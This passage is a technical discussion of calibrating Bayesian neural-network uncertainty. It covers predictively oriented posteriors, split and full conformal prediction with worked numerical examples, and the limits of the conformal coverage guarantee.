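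In the example with assumed noise 0.1 and real noise 0.5, the best mixture gives the constant a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 - 0.01} = 0.49$, however many observations there are. Its 95% intervals for new observations contain 95% of them, but its interval for the constant is ±0.96, ten times as wide as it should be with 100 observations. The exponent of 0.04 gives a correct interval for the constant, but its 95% intervals for new observations contain only 34% of them.

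With SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen want the true regression function, so they regard a mixture that outperforms every member of the model as a warning. The predictive approach seeks such a mixture because its only goal is good predictions. An analyst who needs the regression function should therefore avoid the predictive approach, while one who needs prediction intervals has less reason to worry about hypercompression.

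White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, tried the approach on scientific models with missing physics. Their first test fitted a straight line to 40 points from a curve $2x^p + 1$ with known noise, for several values of $p$. The ordinary posterior was equally narrow however curved the data were, because its covariance for a linear model depends on the inputs and the noise level but not on the outputs. The predictively oriented intervals widened as the curvature grew and contained the data, but they were also wider than the ordinary ones when the line was nearly right.

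The second test modelled a pollutant carried by groundwater, using 64 noisy concentration measurements and an equation that left out dispersion. The ordinary intervals missed much of the data and narrowed around wrong values for the flow speed and the diffusion rate. The predictive intervals covered the data and were less biased, though the diffusion estimate was still somewhat off. Adding an approximate dispersion term made the predictions more informative, but the ordinary intervals were still too narrow. The paper shows these results in plots and does not report coverage rates over repeated datasets.

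The method needs many draws because it estimates an average of likelihoods, which a few draws dominate. With 100 draws, the estimated loss was off by as much as 600%, compared with at most about 20% for the ordinary objective, and the estimate took 10,000 draws to stabilize. Scoring each observation separately instead of jointly is easier but changes the result. In the straight-line test, separate scoring raised the total variance of the two parameters from 0.44 to 1.96.

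HMC cannot sample these distributions directly, because it needs a function $U(w)$ that depends only on the weights, and here the density at one setting of the weights depends on the whole distribution. The 2025 proposal instead samples them with mean-field Langevin dynamics. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any setting of the weights, which makes a much broader family of Markov chain methods usable. They illustrate it on spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology.

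For a network, the approach could cover errors from a wrong noise level or missing structure, but it would attribute them to uncertainty about the weights. The resulting spread fits the errors at the training inputs but may be too wide or too narrow elsewhere.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the posterior alone and uses held-out data to set the width of the intervals. The split version works with a single HMC run:

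1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of $m$ points.
2. Run HMC on the training set and compute the predictive mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$.
3. For each calibration point, compute the score $|y_i - \mu(x_i)|/s(x_i)$.
4. For intervals with stated probability $\gamma$, let $k$ be $(m+1)\gamma$ rounded up, and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest score.
5. For a new input $x_*$, report $\mu(x_*) \pm q\,s(x_*)$.

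Suppose nine calibration points have scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.5, and the analyst wants 80% intervals. Then $k = 8$ and $q = 2.8$. If a new prediction has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, the calibrated interval is $4 \pm 1.4$. The original Gaussian interval uses 1.28 standard deviations, giving $4 \pm 0.64$, which is less than half as wide.

The guarantee rests on a symmetry argument. If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ scores. Without ties, the probability that it is at most $q$ is therefore exactly

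$$\frac{k}{m+1} \ge \gamma$$

The argument does not depend on the prior, the noise model or the sampler. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, and that the choice of score affects only the size of the intervals. Conformal prediction therefore corrects average coverage even if the chains missed a mode. A value of $q$ far above 1.96 at the 95% level shows that the intervals were too narrow but does not identify the cause.

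Conformal prediction also works for classification. The score can be one minus the probability the model gives to the correct class, and the output is a set of labels. The method adjusts the size of the set whether HMC was overconfident or underconfident, but does not change the class probabilities.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The stated probability is an average over both calibration sets and new points. The coverage from a single calibration set has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points with nine calibration points and 80% intervals, and 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration points and 95% intervals. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration points, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores. Holding out 19 of the 82 points in the sine-curve experiment would remove almost a quarter of the data from training.

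The average is also over inputs, so gaps in the training data are a particular risk. A random calibration set also has few points in the gap, so $q$ depends almost entirely on the scores outside it. If HMC's intervals are too wide outside the gap, $q$ is small, and the correction also narrows the intervals inside the gap, which may already have been too narrow.

Exchangeability fails when the inputs shift between calibration and use. Haußmann and colleagues point out that most uncertainty methods share this weakness, since they are calibrated only for independent data from a single source. Grouped data cause a similar problem. In the earlier example where a network learned each group's shared error, a random calibration set would leave coverage of new groups at 83%, so the analyst should hold out whole groups instead. With one score per group, a 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 calibration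 groups.

Conformal intervals cover new observations, not the underlying function. In the example with assumed noise 0.1, conformal prediction raises coverage of new observations from 30% to 95% but leaves coverage of the constant at 30%. The fit must also exclude the calibration points, so an analyst who uses held-out data to fit a noise variance, as Jordahn and colleagues do, needs another set of points for the conformal step.

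### Using all the data with posterior samples

Full conformal prediction does not need a calibration set. For each candidate value $y$ at the new input, the analyst adds the pair $(x_*, y)$ to the data, refits the model, and computes the posterior predictive density of each of the $n+1$ points. The candidate stays in the 95% set if its density is not among the lowest 5%. With 500 observations and 100 candidate values, this takes 100 fits. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a stricter version in which the analyst scores each point using a model fitted to the other $n$ points, which raises the number of fits to 50,100.

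Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, replace the refitting with a reweighting of existing draws. Adding one observation multiplies the posterior by the likelihood of that observation, so each draw $w_s$ gets the weight

$$\omega_s(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x_*, w_s)}{\sum_{r} p(y \mid x_*, w_r)}$$

and the density of point $i$ under the enlarged dataset is approximately $\sum_s \omega_s(y)\, p(y_i \mid x_i, w_s)$. Take two draws that give the candidate densities of 1.6 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.89 and 0.11, so the candidate's own density rises from 0.9 to 1.44 because it now counts as part of the data. One HMC run is then enough for every candidate and every new input.

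Reweighting the posterior draws instead of refitting with each candidate weakens the coverage guarantee, which requires that the fit treat all $n+1$ points alike. An exact posterior meets this requirement, but reweighted draws meet it only if the weights are reliable. Suppose the function at $x_*$ has a posterior standard deviation of 0.4, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the candidate lies 0.8 from the mean. Then 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of only about 54. Fong and Holmes suggest checking the weights and smoothing the largest ones if necessary. The weights are most uneven in wide gaps in the data, and reweighting cannot add draws from a mode that the chains never reached.

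The split method avoids this problem because it fixes the draws before using the calibration points. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) combines the two ideas, using the reweighted density as the score on held-out points. It also aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set, not only on average over calibration sets.

A good posterior still helps keep conformal sets small. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* reports that when the Bayesian model matches the process that generated the data, its predictive density gives the smallest sets, on average, of any conformal method with at least the same coverage. With a poor prior or a biased sampler, the sets keep their average coverage but become larger than necessary.
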